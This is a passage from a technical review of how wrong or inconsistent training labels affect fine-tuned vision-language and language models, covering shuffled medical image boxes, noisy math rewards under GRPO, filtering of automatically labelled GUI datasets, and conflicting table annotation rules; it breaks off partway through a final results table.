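A box label teaches a model both how to write a box and where to put it. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, separated the two by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three datasets. The first contained only 7,765 questions and answers about medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. The second added to these questions requests such as "Locate the liver", but with the boxes shuffled so that they gave no information about the right place. The third instead added the same kind of request with the true boxes, and these requests made up about 15% of its examples.

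The researchers then tested each model on 418 requests to locate something in an image and on medical questions from SLAKE, one of the two training datasets. In the table, "open" questions need a descriptive answer and "closed" questions need a yes, a no or a single word.

| Training | Mean IoU | Boxes with IoU of 0.5 or more | Open questions | Closed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.111 | 4.1% | 37.2 | 64.6 |
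| Answers only | no boxes | 0% | 80.0 | 77.1 |
| Answers and shuffled boxes | 0.021 | 0.2% | 80.3 | 79.7 |
| Answers and true boxes | 0.390 | 40.2% | 83.0 | 78.4 |

After training on answers alone, the model didn't return a single readable box. It replied with phrases such as "Left Lung", and a second training run with a different random seed had the same result. When trained with shuffled boxes, the model returned a readable box for all 418 requests. Those boxes were almost useless, with a mean IoU below the 0.10 that a fixed box in the centre of every image would score.

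A model can therefore learn the format perfectly from labels that are all wrong. Developers often check whether a structured output parses, but this check would not have revealed the problem. The model trained on shuffled boxes also gave boxes in reply to questions unrelated to location, while the model trained on true boxes gave none on 93% of such questions.

Training on true boxes improved mean IoU most, in relative terms, on small targets. It rose from the original model's 0.012 to 0.237 for the smallest quarter of targets, and from 0.261 to 0.479 for the largest quarter. Nearly half of the test images had also appeared in training, but mean IoU on the rest was still 0.360.

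Shuffling the boxes did no visible harm to the answers. The three trained models' scores differ slightly, but the second answers-only run scored 83.0 and 80.1, so these differences are within the variation between runs. In ReVISE, errors in the boxes did lower the answer scores, possibly because the training methods differ. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on boxes and answers as separate examples, whereas ReVISE combines both in one reward, so a bad box can change which answer training favours. Chen and colleagues also scored answers by matching words and did not check the scores against human judgement, so they could have missed small effects.

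Shuffling is an extreme form of error, and the experiment did not test partial shuffling, such as 20% of the boxes. It also can't show whether shuffled boxes destroyed the original model's weak ability to locate objects, because training on answers may already have done so and the answers-only model produced no boxes to score.

### Wrong answers in text problems

The studies that vary the share of wrong labels in reinforcement learning use text-only problems, mostly in mathematics. Answers to these problems are either right or wrong, whereas a click can miss its target by two pixels or by two hundred. The studies are still useful because they use GRPO and disagree about how many wrong labels it can tolerate.

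Zhu and Kang, whose experiment with a model's own wrong answers is described above, found no safe level of error. They also tried five modified versions of GRPO with half of the labels wrong. One of these, PGFC, adjusts the rewards for known error rates, and they gave it the true rates. None of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels.

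In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found much more tolerance of wrong labels. They trained Qwen and Llama models on 2,048 problems in mathematics, science or graph puzzles. In most cases, test scores stayed close to those from clean labels when up to 30% of the labels were wrong. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with as many as 70% wrong. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on the graph puzzles, did worse once 50% were wrong.

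Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model had written as the corrupted labels. Rahman and colleagues similarly sampled 96 answers to each problem and used the most common wrong one. The GRPO calculation in the previous section implies that the most common wrong answer should do more damage, because the model gives it more often. The type of wrong answer therefore can't explain why Rahman and colleagues saw less harm.

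The groups differed in how carefully they checked that the wrong answers were wrong. Zhu and Kang started from an existing dataset of "incorrect" answers and found that 8 of the first 20 they checked were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one was listed, and the checking program sometimes failed to recognise a correct answer written in another form. Zhu and Kang then checked the whole dataset with GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and manual sampling, and removed 16.4% of it.

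Rahman and colleagues used a program to check answers. If their mathematics labels contained the same share of mistakes, a set described as 70% wrong would actually be about 59% wrong. The share of mistakes could be higher, because a correct answer that the program wrongly rejects is likely to be the most common "wrong" answer. These mistakes could explain some of the tolerance for wrong labels, but probably not all of it. Zhu and Kang saw clear losses with 50% wrong labels.

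Other differences may matter as much. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so the model was able to find a correct answer to every problem. Zhu and Kang used problems that the model had answered incorrectly, and a learning rate five times as high. The groups also describe their results differently. One calls a loss of one or two points a "measurable" penalty, while the other might describe the same loss as "close to" clean performance. The disagreement may be mostly about wording at 10–30% wrong labels, but at 70% the results themselves conflict. Neither group trained on the other's labels in its own setup, which would be the direct way to resolve the conflict.

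Rahman and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's tolerance for wrong labels depends on what it already knew. On mathematics, their Llama model earned almost the same training reward however many labels were wrong, so it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones. With 70% of labels wrong, a Llama model improved only after extra pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and it improved most when it was then fine-tuned on worked reasoning. If this carries over to grounding, a model that already understands interfaces well should tolerate inaccurate bounding boxes better than one that is new to interfaces.

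### Wrong answers that a model would never give

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared two kinds of wrong label. They replaced correct answers either with text that the model was unlikely ever to write or with wrong answers that it produced during training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. The table gives its average score on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 24.8 before training.

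| Share of wrong labels | Answers the model is unlikely to give | Answers the model gives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Wrong labels that matched the model's own mistakes did more damage than other wrong labels at every level of corruption, as the theory predicts. When 90% of the labels were corrupted this way, the model ended up worse than before training. In grounding, a label that matches the model's own mistakes is roughly equivalent to a box on a neighbouring icon that the model sometimes clicks, while the other kind is closer to a box on an empty patch of the screen.

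The first kind of label still lowered the score, by 8.4 points as the share of these labels rose from 10% to 50%, although in theory it only wastes examples. A shortage of usable problems explains part of the drop, since training on 4,000 problems instead of 800 raised the score at 50% from 36.1 to 40.5. It doesn't explain why the score stayed flat from 50% to 90%, when only 80 problems had correct labels. The study has no run with entirely clean labels, so the total loss is unknown.

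Yang and colleagues also found a method that helps. It replaces a label with the model's own most common answer if that answer has become more frequent during training and matches the most common answer from earlier rounds. With half of the labels wrong, it raised the average score by 8.8 points for the first kind of error and 6.4 for the second. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhu and Kang's result, because the five methods they tested change how the model learns from a reward but leave the wrong label in place.

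Replacing labels in this way works only if the model's most common answer is usually correct. In Yang and colleagues' main test, that answer was correct for over 60% of the problems by the end of the early phase, and for more than 90% of those whose labels the method chose to replace. A grounding model that regularly confuses two icons would not meet this condition, so the method could replace a correct box with the model's wrong one.

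### Repeated boxes without corrupted labels

Some malformed outputs have little to do with label errors. In *Dense Coordinate-List Fine-Tuning Induces a Controllable Interference Surface in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Jiang and Pan (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B on 160 photographs of power-line equipment to list every object in an image with its box. They did not alter the labels. F1 on 80 new images rose from 0.007 to 0.448, with boxes counted as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.3. But exact copies of earlier records also rose from 0.2% to 8.0% of the model's output, and in the worst case the same record appeared 23 times. The share of outputs that were valid JSON fell from 96% to 81%.

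Incomplete labels should have the opposite effect, since a model trained on them learns to end its lists too early. The repetition also appeared, in milder form, with Qwen3-VL-8B and with photographs from COCO. Varying the number of trained weights over a sixteenfold range barely changed the longest run of repeats.

A simple rule at the output stage closes the list when the model is about to write an identical record for the second time. This removed every exact repeat, made all the outputs valid JSON and left F1 almost unchanged at 0.450. The repetition had reduced accuracy only slightly in the original outputs because 99.5% of the correct boxes came before the first repeat. Banning repeated three-token sequences instead ruined the output because valid coordinate lists contain many of them.

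When Zhou and colleagues asked the same fine-tuned model for JSON without boxes, it produced no repeats, even in longer answers. They conclude that the problem is specific to lists of coordinates. But the longer answers had exactly eight entries with fixed field names, so the model didn't have to decide when to stop. It may have trouble ending any list of unknown length.

The researchers did not audit the labels or train on a corrupted version, so they can't rule out that label errors contributed. Still, if a model's output contains repeated records, it makes sense to try the stopping rule before paying for new annotation.

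### What artificial errors leave out

The jitter in the ReVISE experiment goes in all directions and is smaller for smaller boxes, so the label of a small icon moves by only a pixel or two. It can't show the effect of a constant offset, such as the one caused by an unrecorded toolbar, and neither of the experiments with boxes tested such an offset. The closest evidence is the arithmetic experiment described earlier, in which one-sided errors did more lasting damage than errors in both directions.

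Artificial errors are also spread more evenly than real ones. In the text studies, researchers chose at random which problems to mislabel. Real errors in interface data cluster in particular places, such as unnamed icons, moving menus and crowded screens. A model may see few correct examples of these and so have little chance to learn the right answer. Tests with artificial errors can also overstate how well error-detection programs work, since some find planted errors easily but struggle with real ones.

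In one experiment with real errors, Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset in which people had translated questions into the database query language SQL. This is a text task, but it resembles structured output because the answer has to follow a strict form. One researcher checked and corrected each example, and a second verified the correction. They found errors in 372 examples (62%), many of the kind that come from ambiguous questions or a misunderstanding of the data.

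They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both versions and tested them on a separate set with corrected labels. The models trained on the original labels were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate. Zhu and Kang measured a similar drop in mathematics when every label was wrong. The tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison, but the result gives no reason to think that real errors are less harmful than artificial ones.

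PGFC did not reliably help here either, and models trained with it still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on corrected labels. The method assumes that errors occur independently in each example and at a known rate. In BIRD, whether a label is wrong depends on the question, and the error rate is unknown until someone checks the labels.

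## Cleaning automatically labelled interface datasets

Real interface datasets contain errors that nobody added on purpose, so researchers don't know in advance how many there are and have to find them with a filter or by hand. Two teams trained the same model on filtered and unfiltered data, and in both cases the filtered data gave better results, by up to 4.4 percentage points. But the filters also changed which elements the model was trained on, so fewer wrong labels may explain only part of the gain.

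### From 0.2% to 40%

*OmegaUse* pooled six public datasets with 1.66 million examples in total. The largest were Gou and colleagues' UGround web data (750,000 examples) and the desktop part of OS-Atlas (490,000). The paper reports observing substantial errors in nearly 40% of the pool, including misaligned boxes and ambiguous instructions, but gives no sample size or separate rates for the six datasets.

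*UIPro* (2025), which describes a model for operating phones and websites, gives the share of invalid elements in each of eight sources.

| Source | Type of data | Invalid elements |
|---|---|---|
| WAE | Raw element lists from apps | 29.0% |
| MobileViews | Raw element lists from apps | 24.5% |
| WebUI | Raw element lists from web pages | 14.4% |
| AndroidControl | Recorded phone sessions | 11.5% |
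| MultiUI | Finished training examples | 3.0% |
| Common Crawl | Web pages visited by the team's own crawler | 2.5% |
| Android Emulator | Phone screens the team recorded itself | 0.4% |
| SeeClick-Web | Finished training examples | 0.2% |

The four worst sources are raw data that other groups collected. The rates are much lower where another team had already turned the data into training examples, or where the researchers collected the screens themselves. WAE, the worst source, is also the largest, with 7.5 million of the 20.6 million tasks in the final training set. The average rate, weighted by the number of tasks from each source, is about 16%.

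SeeClick's web data has the lowest rate in the table, 0.2%, and is also part of the OmegaUse pool. It may be cleaner than the rest of that pool, but the two teams also counted different things. *UIPro* calls an element invalid if it fails any of a few programmatic checks. A box 15 pixels to the right of a bell icon would usually pass those checks, and so would "Click the bell" on a screen with two bells. The 0.2% therefore leaves out many of the errors that *OmegaUse* counted.

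### Where the errors come from

The two studies also name different causes. *OmegaUse* cites rendering offsets, the mismatch between code and screenshot that *GTA1* attributes to animations and delays. *UIPro* found elements that were blank because the page had not finished loading, and invisible ones, such as the entries of a closed menu. It also found elements that shared the same box, such as a button and the image inside it.

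Different errors need different checks. A program can recognise a blank element from its pixels alone. Detecting a shifted box requires a second estimate of the element's position. Detecting an ambiguous instruction requires comparing the instruction with everything else on the screen, which usually takes a person or another vision-language model.

### Six rules

*UIPro* relies mainly on checks that need no vision-language model:

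1. Remove an element if its box lies outside the screenshot or has no area.
2. Remove it if it covers more than 65% of the screen. Such an element is probably a container, and its centre often falls on something smaller inside it.
3. Remove it if its shorter side is under 18 pixels. The researchers derived this limit from Google's advice on the size of touch targets, adjusted for low-density screens.
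4. Remove it if the colours inside the box barely vary (a standard deviation below 5).
5. If several elements have the same box, keep only one.
6. If the element should contain text, read the text in the screenshot with character-recognition software and compare it with the text in the code. Remove the element if the similarity score is below 22.

The researchers chose the 65% limit and the colour threshold by trial, looking for values that removed many bad elements without losing too many good ones. The filters will still remove some good elements. An empty text field looks blank if its box lies just inside the border, and a 16-pixel toolbar icon is too small to pass, although people often click such icons.

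The sixth rule can also catch a misplaced box around text, because the software will read the wrong text or none, but it doesn't help with icons. A box 15 pixels to the right of a 24-pixel bell icon still contains part of the bell, so it isn't blank, and it passes every other rule too.

The datasets of recorded phone sessions needed further work. AndroidControl stores the point a person tapped but not the element's box, so the researchers used the smallest element containing that point. In AITW, another of these datasets, they found the same action recorded several times in a row. They also merged conflicting action names, which came from differing conventions rather than wrong labels.

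### A gain of 1.9 points

To test the rules, the researchers trained their smaller model (about 3 billion parameters) on 6.7 million tasks with and without filtering. Each of the six scores is the percentage of clicks that land inside the annotated box.

| Test set | Without filtering | With filtering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuncPred (find an element by its function) | 64.3 | 66.7 | 2.4 |
| ScreenSpot (phones, desktops and web pages) | 55.7 | 56.4 | 0.7 |
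| MOTIF (phone apps) | 66.9 | 69.2 | 2.3 |
| RefExp (phone apps) | 43.5 | 45.8 | 2.3 |
| VisualWebBench, elements | 50.6 | 52.3 | 1.7 |
| VisualWebBench, actions | 32.0 | 34.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 52.2 | 54.1 | 1.9 |

The gain on ScreenSpot amounts to about nine of its 1,272 instructions. The other gains are larger, and all six differences are in the same direction, but *UIPro* reports only one score per condition, so variation between training runs could account for some of the improvement.

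Adding data helped more than filtering did. When the same model trained on all 20.6 million filtered tasks, its mean score on these six tests was 58.7, 4.6 points higher than with 6.7 million. The mix of tasks probably changed as well, since the FuncPred score fell by 8.4 points while the other five scores rose.

The theory of fine-tuning roughly predicts a small gain from cleaning. With about 16% of the labels invalid, greedy decoding should still choose the correct answer for most elements. Many of the removed labels also pointed at blank areas or hidden text, which a model is unlikely to confuse with a visible button. Shifted boxes and labels that point to the wrong element should do more harm, but the rules don't remove most of them.

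The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels. Three of the rules remove elements for being large, small or duplicated, even if their labels are correct. The filtered training data therefore has a larger share of distinct elements of ordinary size, which may be closer to what the test sets contain. Testing each rule separately would show how much of the 1.9 points came from removing these elements.

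### A second opinion from a detector

Shifted boxes are the target of the filter in *GTA1*, which keeps a label only if it reaches an IoU of 0.3 with some box from the detector OmniParser. How large a shift gets through depends on the width of the element. By the earlier formula for sideways shifts, a label that sits d pixels to one side of an element w pixels wide passes a threshold of τ if

d ≤ w (1 − τ) / (1 + τ)

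At τ = 0.3 the limit is 54% of the width, and at the 0.5 that *GroundGUI* uses, it is 33%. On the 24-pixel bell, a label fails at 0.3 once it has shifted by 13 pixels, which is also when its centre leaves the icon. The 0.3 threshold therefore removes the labels whose centre misses the target and keeps most of the others, which suits a model that only has to click somewhere on the element but would be a poor choice for one that has to return accurate boxes.

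The calculation assumes that the label is closest to the detected box for its own element, but the filter accepts a match with any element on the screen. Suppose a toolbar has 24-pixel icons with 8-pixel gaps, and a rendering error shifts every label 32 pixels to the right. Each label now sits on the next icon, so all but the last in the row pass, and every instruction that passes is paired with the wrong icon. The same thing can happen in a menu or table whenever the offset is close to the spacing between elements.

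The detector can also be wrong. The filter discards a correct label if the detector misses a faint icon, or if it draws one box around a bell and its caption when the label covers only the bell. The remaining examples will tend to be elements that OmniParser finds easily.

*GTA1* trained on 70,000 examples and scored 50.1% with its 7-billion-parameter model on ScreenSpot-Pro, a difficult test set of professional software on high-resolution screens. Its ablation compares rewards but does not compare filtered with unfiltered data, so how much the filter contributed to the score is unknown.

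### Grading by a larger model

In *GUI-Spotlight*, Lei, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to check instructions as well as boxes. They first discarded blurred screenshots and any example whose box covered less than 1% of the image. The remaining examples had to pass three tests.

In the first test, the model rates how clear and unambiguous the instruction is, from 0 to 10, and the example needs a score above 6. In the second, the model draws its own box for the instruction, and a formula compares this box P with the label G:

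S = 5 × |P ∩ G| / |G| + 5 × |P ∩ G| / |P|

The first term is the share of the label that the model's box covers, and the second is the share of the model's box that lies inside the label. Identical boxes score 10, and an example needs at least 6 to pass. The third test requires two boxes that the model drew independently to have an IoU of at least 0.4. This is meant to remove examples where the model's box matched the label by luck.

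Two boxes of the same size can be offset sideways by up to 40% of their width and still score 6, which is 9.6 pixels for the bell. A score of 6 is easier to reach when one box lies inside the other, because one of the two terms is then always 5 and the smaller box only has to cover a fifth of the larger one. If the label covers only the bell and the model's box also includes the 100-pixel caption, the pair scores 5.97 and narrowly fails.

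About half of UGround passed all the checks. The rejected half may include correct labels, because the filter also rejects a correct label when the model makes a mistake. This happens more often on harder screens. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is right on 94.0% of ScreenSpot-v2, the corrected version of ScreenSpot, but on only 53.3% of ScreenSpot-Pro. On screens as hard as ScreenSpot-Pro's, the filter would reject close to half of all labels even if every one were correct.

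The 1% rule is harder to understand. On a 1,920×1,080 screenshot, it removes every element smaller than a 144-pixel square, which would include the bell icon and the average element in GroundCUA. Few links or buttons on an ordinary web page are that large, so it is surprising that half of UGround could pass. The true threshold may have been lower than the one in the paper. If not, the filter removed nearly all the small targets, where label errors matter most and a model needs the most practice.

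Lei and colleagues also collected 15,000 high-resolution examples from websites and kept 11,600 of them after similar checks. They trained on about 18,500 examples in all, which raised the starting model's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 38.7% to 52.8%. The training also taught the model to zoom in on parts of the screen over several steps, which probably accounts for much of the improvement. They ran ablations on the learning algorithm and the rewards but not on the filter.

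### Training, filtering and training again

A team can also use its own model as the filter. StepFun's *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) describes a loop that starts with training a model on raw public data. The model then attempts each example several times, and the share of successful attempts is the example's pass rate. Examples with a high pass rate go into the next round of training, starting with the easy ones. Those with a pass rate of zero are left out at first.

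StepFun acknowledges that the zero-pass group mixes wrong labels with hard examples. To help separate them, it uses a language model to sort the tasks into three levels: locating something, understanding what it does, and working out what the user wants. A failure on a simple task suggests a bad label, while a failure on a complex one may only mean that the model has more to learn. The team later rewrites the failed examples with step-by-step explanations and fuller annotations and returns them to training.

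With few attempts, a model may fail every time on a difficult but correctly labelled example. If it finds the target 5% of the time, eight attempts will all fail in 66% of cases, compared with 17% if it finds the target 20% of the time. Even with many more attempts, a success rate of zero would not show whether the label or the model was at fault.

A high pass rate can also mislead, because the model has already trained on the labels it is checking. Suppose one collection script places every box 13 pixels too far to the right. After the first round, the model has learned to click with the same offset on those screens, so the wrong labels pass. Any correct labels for similar screens would fail more often, and the loop would remove them. Pass rates are therefore much better at finding random errors than systematic ones. A model that had never trained on that source would check its labels more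 reliably.

StepFun reports annotation accuracy of over 90%, but this figure is for a separate system that judges whether a whole sequence of actions completed its task. The figure does not measure how many boxes are correct after the loop.

### From 4.8 million examples to 12,000

Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025), in *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents*, used a model's failures in the opposite way. They started with 4.8 million examples from two public collections, AriaUI and ShowUI-Desktop, and had Qwen2.5-VL-3B, without further training, try to find each target. If the centre of its predicted box fell inside the label, they discarded the example as too easy. They kept the examples it failed on because they thought the model could learn from them.

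Keeping only the examples that a model fails on can raise the share of wrong labels in a dataset. If 40% of the labels are wrong, and the model never matches a wrong label but finds 80% of the correctly labelled targets, then out of 100 examples it fails on all 40 with wrong labels and 12 of the 60 with correct ones. Wrong labels make up 77% of the 52 examples kept.

To remove mislabelled examples, the researchers trained a second copy of the model to judge whether an instruction matches a box. They trained it on the easy examples because the untrained model had agreed with those labels. They kept the original box in half of the training pairs and replaced it in the rest with the box of another element on the same screen. They then tested this copy on three sets of human-made labels, using the same kind of substitution.

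| Test set | Correct pairs accepted | Wrong pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot | 92.1% | 4.5% |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 94.2% | 5.1% |
| OSWorld-G | 52.9% | 7.6% |

On OSWorld-G, which consists of desktop screens, the ranker rejected nearly half of the correct pairs. In the example with 77% wrong labels, the ranker would reduce that share to about 14% if it performed as it did on ScreenSpot, but only to about 32% if it performed as it did on OSWorld-G. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit caution that results on clean benchmarks probably overstate performance on noisy data.

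The substitution also leaves a gap in training and testing, because every wrong pair has a box that neatly fits some other element. Neither stage includes boxes that are 13 pixels off target or cover an empty area, so the ranker's accuracy on them is unknown. The ranker would work well alongside the detector check in *GTA1*, which catches shifted boxes but accepts a box on the wrong element.

The researchers next reduced repetition in the AriaUI examples. Automatic labelling of a spreadsheet can produce hundreds of instructions such as "Click on Cell F42", which may all be correct but teach a model much the same thing. The researchers grouped the examples by the model's internal representation of the screenshot and instruction, then kept the example nearest the centre of each group. Finally, they used GPT-4o mini to remove ambiguous instructions and checked the remaining examples by hand.

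Only a small part of the 400-fold reduction came from removing errors. To save computing time, the researchers randomly discarded 90% of AriaUI, by far the larger collection, before any filtering. The grouping step set the number of groups at 10% of the data. If each of these steps cut the data tenfold, together they account for a factor of 100, and the removal of easy examples, mismatched boxes and ambiguous instructions accounts for the remaining factor of about four.

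### Testing the 12,000 examples

Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit compared their selection with the original data by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B on each. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and repeated the comparison with eight settings of rank, which determines the number of added weights, and alpha, which scales their effect.

| Rank / alpha | ScreenSpot, original data | ScreenSpot, filtered | ScreenSpot-v2, original data | ScreenSpot-v2, filtered |
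|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 / 16 | 76.6 | 81.0 | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| 64 / 32 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 79.5 | 82.7 |
| 128 / 64 | 77.3 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 82.9 |
| 256 / 128 | 77.3 | 80.2 | 79.6 | 82.9 |
| 32 / 64 | 78.6 | 81.4 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| 64 / 128 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 80.7 | 81.5 |
| 128 / 256 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| 256 / 512 | 69.4 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 72.6 |

Models trained on the filtered data scored higher in all sixteen comparisons, with an average gain of 2.4 points on each test set. Chance is a much less likely explanation for this result across eight pairs of training runs than it would be for one. But the gain depends on the settings. On ScreenSpot it ranges from 0.3 to 4.4 points, and it is smallest where the added weights have the strongest effect and both versions score badly.

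*GTA1* lists Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before this training, at 80.9% on ScreenSpot-v2. None of the eight models trained on the original data reached that score, whereas six of the eight trained on filtered data exceeded it, though the test setups may differ slightly. Training on the original data seems to have either not helped the model on this test or slightly harmed it. Wrong labels could cause that, as could long training on repetitive examples that the model already handled correctly.

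The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the two sets differ in size, difficulty, variety and label quality. A control using a random sample of 12,000 examples from the original data would show the effect of size. Another control could use 12,000 hard and varied examples chosen without the ranker, the ambiguity check or the manual check. If that set did as well as the filtered one, the gain would have little to do with label errors. It would probably do much worse, because selecting failures strongly concentrates wrong labels.

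The comparison also covers only supervised fine-tuning. Training with GRPO on the filtered data gave the best results in the study, 83.9% on ScreenSpot and 86.6% on ScreenSpot-v2, but there was no GRPO run on the original data.

### Correcting labels instead of removing them

*OmegaUse* relied on people for the final check, arguing that automatic filters are often unreliable at identifying good examples. The team first cut the pool from 1.66 million examples to 300,000 by removing redundant and very simple ones. Annotators then moved misplaced boxes back onto their elements and rewrote ambiguous or meaningless instructions so that each fitted exactly one element. They discarded blurred screenshots and instructions they could not clarify.

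This left 111,000 examples, about 7% of the pool. If 40% of the pool was faulty, roughly a million examples were not, so most of the discarded examples were probably labelled correctly. The later cut is more surprising, because only 37% of the 300,000 examples survived even though the annotators could repair an example instead of deleting it. Either the error rate in this group was well above 40%, or the annotators applied stricter standards than those used to reach the 40% figure.

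The finished model scored 96.3% on ScreenSpot-v2. It is larger than most of the models discussed here, and its training combined fine-tuning with GRPO, so the score is weak evidence that the cleaning helped.

Unlike the automatic filters described above, correction keeps mislabelled icons in the training set, so the model can still learn from them. This matters because the errors cluster on the elements that are hard to learn.

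It also allows a cleaner experiment, in which a team could train one model on corrected examples and another on the same examples with their original labels. Because the screenshots, the number of examples and the mix of elements would be identical, any reliable difference would come from the corrections. Zhu and Kang used this design with corrected database queries, but the loss for interface data could be quite different from the one they measured on text.

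## When datasets follow different annotation rules

Annotators can correct a label only if they agree on what a correct one looks like, and often several rules are reasonable. For example, the box around an icon may include its caption in one dataset but not in another. If a developer combines the two datasets for training, the model learns from conflicting labels. If the developer trains on one and tests on the other, the model loses points for following the rule it learned.

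Smock and colleagues call such datasets misaligned and measured both effects in a 2023 study of tables. The study predates current vision-language models and used an object detector, but it changed only the data.

### Three collections of tables

The researchers trained on PubTables-1M, which has nearly a million tables from scientific articles, and FinTabNet, which has about 113,000 from financial reports. They tested on ICDAR-2013, a much smaller collection that experts annotated by hand for a competition. Its test split has 158 tables, so getting one more table right raises accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points.

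The Table Transformer model draws boxes around a table's rows, columns and headers, and a program works out the cells from where the boxes cross. During testing, the program received the correct words and their positions, so the scores measure whether the model found the right structure, not whether it could read the text.

FinTabNet's labels conflicted with those of the other datasets, and sometimes with each other. Some cell boxes included the dotted lines and others left them out. Many tables also had dollar signs in a column of their own. Financial reports use this layout to line up the signs, but a reader would treat "$ 591,281" as one value. A table with a column of names and two columns of amounts can therefore have five columns in its label instead of three.

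Some labels also contained empty rows used for spacing. Smock and colleagues count these as errors because no rule defines how large a gap must be to count as one row or two. *TABLET* (2025), which describes another model for table structure, found that FinTabNet also merged neighbouring empty cells inconsistently. Merging them makes no difference to someone extracting the data, but it determines whether an answer passes exact match.

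### One picture, eight labels

The most widespread conflict concerned headings. Here is a version of the earlier example table with two more headings:

```
              Sales
Region     2024   2025
Europe
North        12     15
South         9     11
```

Different HTML can produce tables that look the same on the page. "Sales" applies to both years. One author might write it in a cell that spans both columns, `<td colspan="2">Sales</td>`, while another writes it above 2024 and leaves the cell above 2025 empty, `<td>Sales</td><td></td>`. Similarly, "Region" can fill both header rows or only the lower one, and "Europe" can fill its whole row or only the first cell.

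The table has 15 cells if every position in the grid is a separate cell, and 11 if all three headings extend over the empty cells beside them. Each heading can be merged or left unmerged independently, so the same picture has eight possible labels, and exact match counts only one of them as correct. A model that reads every number correctly and always merges the headings would fail if the dataset used any of the other seven labels.

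Smock and colleagues call the splitting of one logical cell into several "oversegmentation". They correct it with canonicalisation, which converts the different versions of a table's label into one standard version. The procedure infers from the arrangement of the cells which rows form the column header and which rows, such as "Europe", are headings for the rows below. It then merges the cells that belong together. In the example, all eight labels would ideally become the version with 11 cells.

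Canonicalisation raised the average number of FinTabNet cells spanning more than one row or column from 0.93 to 2.79 per table, and the number of distinct layouts from 7,647 to 18,480. The tables had looked simpler before because empty cells hid the structure of their headings.

The procedure has to infer what a table's author meant, and some tables provide little evidence. In a table with only two columns, the arrangement of cells doesn't show whether the first row is a heading. The researchers first removed these tables, then restored many of them by using the text of the first row to decide whether it was a heading. They did not measure how often the procedure was right, and they acknowledge that it may introduce new mistakes.

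### Correcting the training set or the test set

PubTables-1M was already canonicalised, so Smock and colleagues left it unchanged and aligned FinTabNet and ICDAR-2013 with it. Exact match on ICDAR-2013 then rose from 65% to 75% for the model trained on PubTables-1M, from 42% to 65% for the one trained on FinTabNet, and from 69% to 81% for the one trained on both.

These gains combine the effects of changing the training data and changing the test set. The full results also include models trained on one version and tested on the other, which helps separate the two effects.

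| Training data | Neither corrected | Only training data corrected | Only test set corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubTables-1M | 64.7 | – | 75.3 | – |
| FinTabNet | 41.7 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 64.6 |
| Both datasets | 68.6 | 67.9 | 78.5 | 81.0 |

For PubTables-1M, the training data was the same throughout, so the whole gain of 10.6 points came from changes to the test set. The model scored lower before because its answers followed a different annotation convention from the test labels, not because it was worse at recognising tables.

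Correcting the test set also accounted for most of the gain for the model trained on the combined datasets. That correction alone added 9.9 points, and correcting FinTabNet as well added another 2.5 points, a difference of only four tables. On the original test set, correcting FinTabNet made the model slightly worse.

Correcting both the training data and the test set raised the score of the model trained on FinTabNet alone by 22.9 points. Correcting only the training data added 8.3 points, and correcting only the test set left the score almost unchanged, probably because the model still split headings the way FinTabNet did. When training and test data follow different rules, correcting only one can therefore bring little or no visible benefit.

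The test set contained mistakes as well as unusual conventions. The researchers first corrected mistakes in 18 tables by hand, some of them in the practice part of the collection. With only these corrections, the model trained on PubTables-1M scored 63.9%, down from 64.7%. Its score rose to 75.3% only after they also canonicalised the labels and made them consistent. Differing conventions therefore seem to account for most of the gain, although the last step included another manual inspection that may have removed a few more mistakes.

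GriTS, a less strict measure than exact match, was much less sensitive to the problem. For the same model, the GriTS score for cell content rose from 0.959 to 0.976, while exact match rose by more than ten points.

### Conflicting data can still help

Accuracy on the corrected test set rose from 75.3% to 78.5% when the uncorrected FinTabNet was added to PubTables-1M. The difference is only five tables and could be chance, but there is no sign that the conflicting labels outweighed the benefit of more varied examples.

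The theory of fine-tuning suggests two explanations. First, PubTables-1M is almost nine times as large, so the model should usually follow its convention when the two conflict. Second, financial and scientific tables look different, so the model may have learned a separate convention for each. A developer who combines two datasets of similar size and appearance could not rely on either effect.

Testing on FinTabNet itself also revealed little of the conflict. A model trained and tested on the original FinTabNet scored 78.7%, compared with 81.2% after all the corrections. The same corrections raised the score by more than 20 points when the test came from a different dataset. A developer who tests only on held-out examples from the training source would probably miss the problem, because those examples follow the same annotation rules as the training data.

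### Which corrections mattered

The researchers corrected FinTabNet in stages and trained a new model after each one. Each stage in the table includes the changes from the stages above it.

| Stage | Main change | Tables left | Original test set | Corrected test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add boxes for rows and columns | 112,474 | 41.7 | 41.1 |
| 2 | Fit the boxes tightly around the text | 109,367 | 43.6 | 40.5 |
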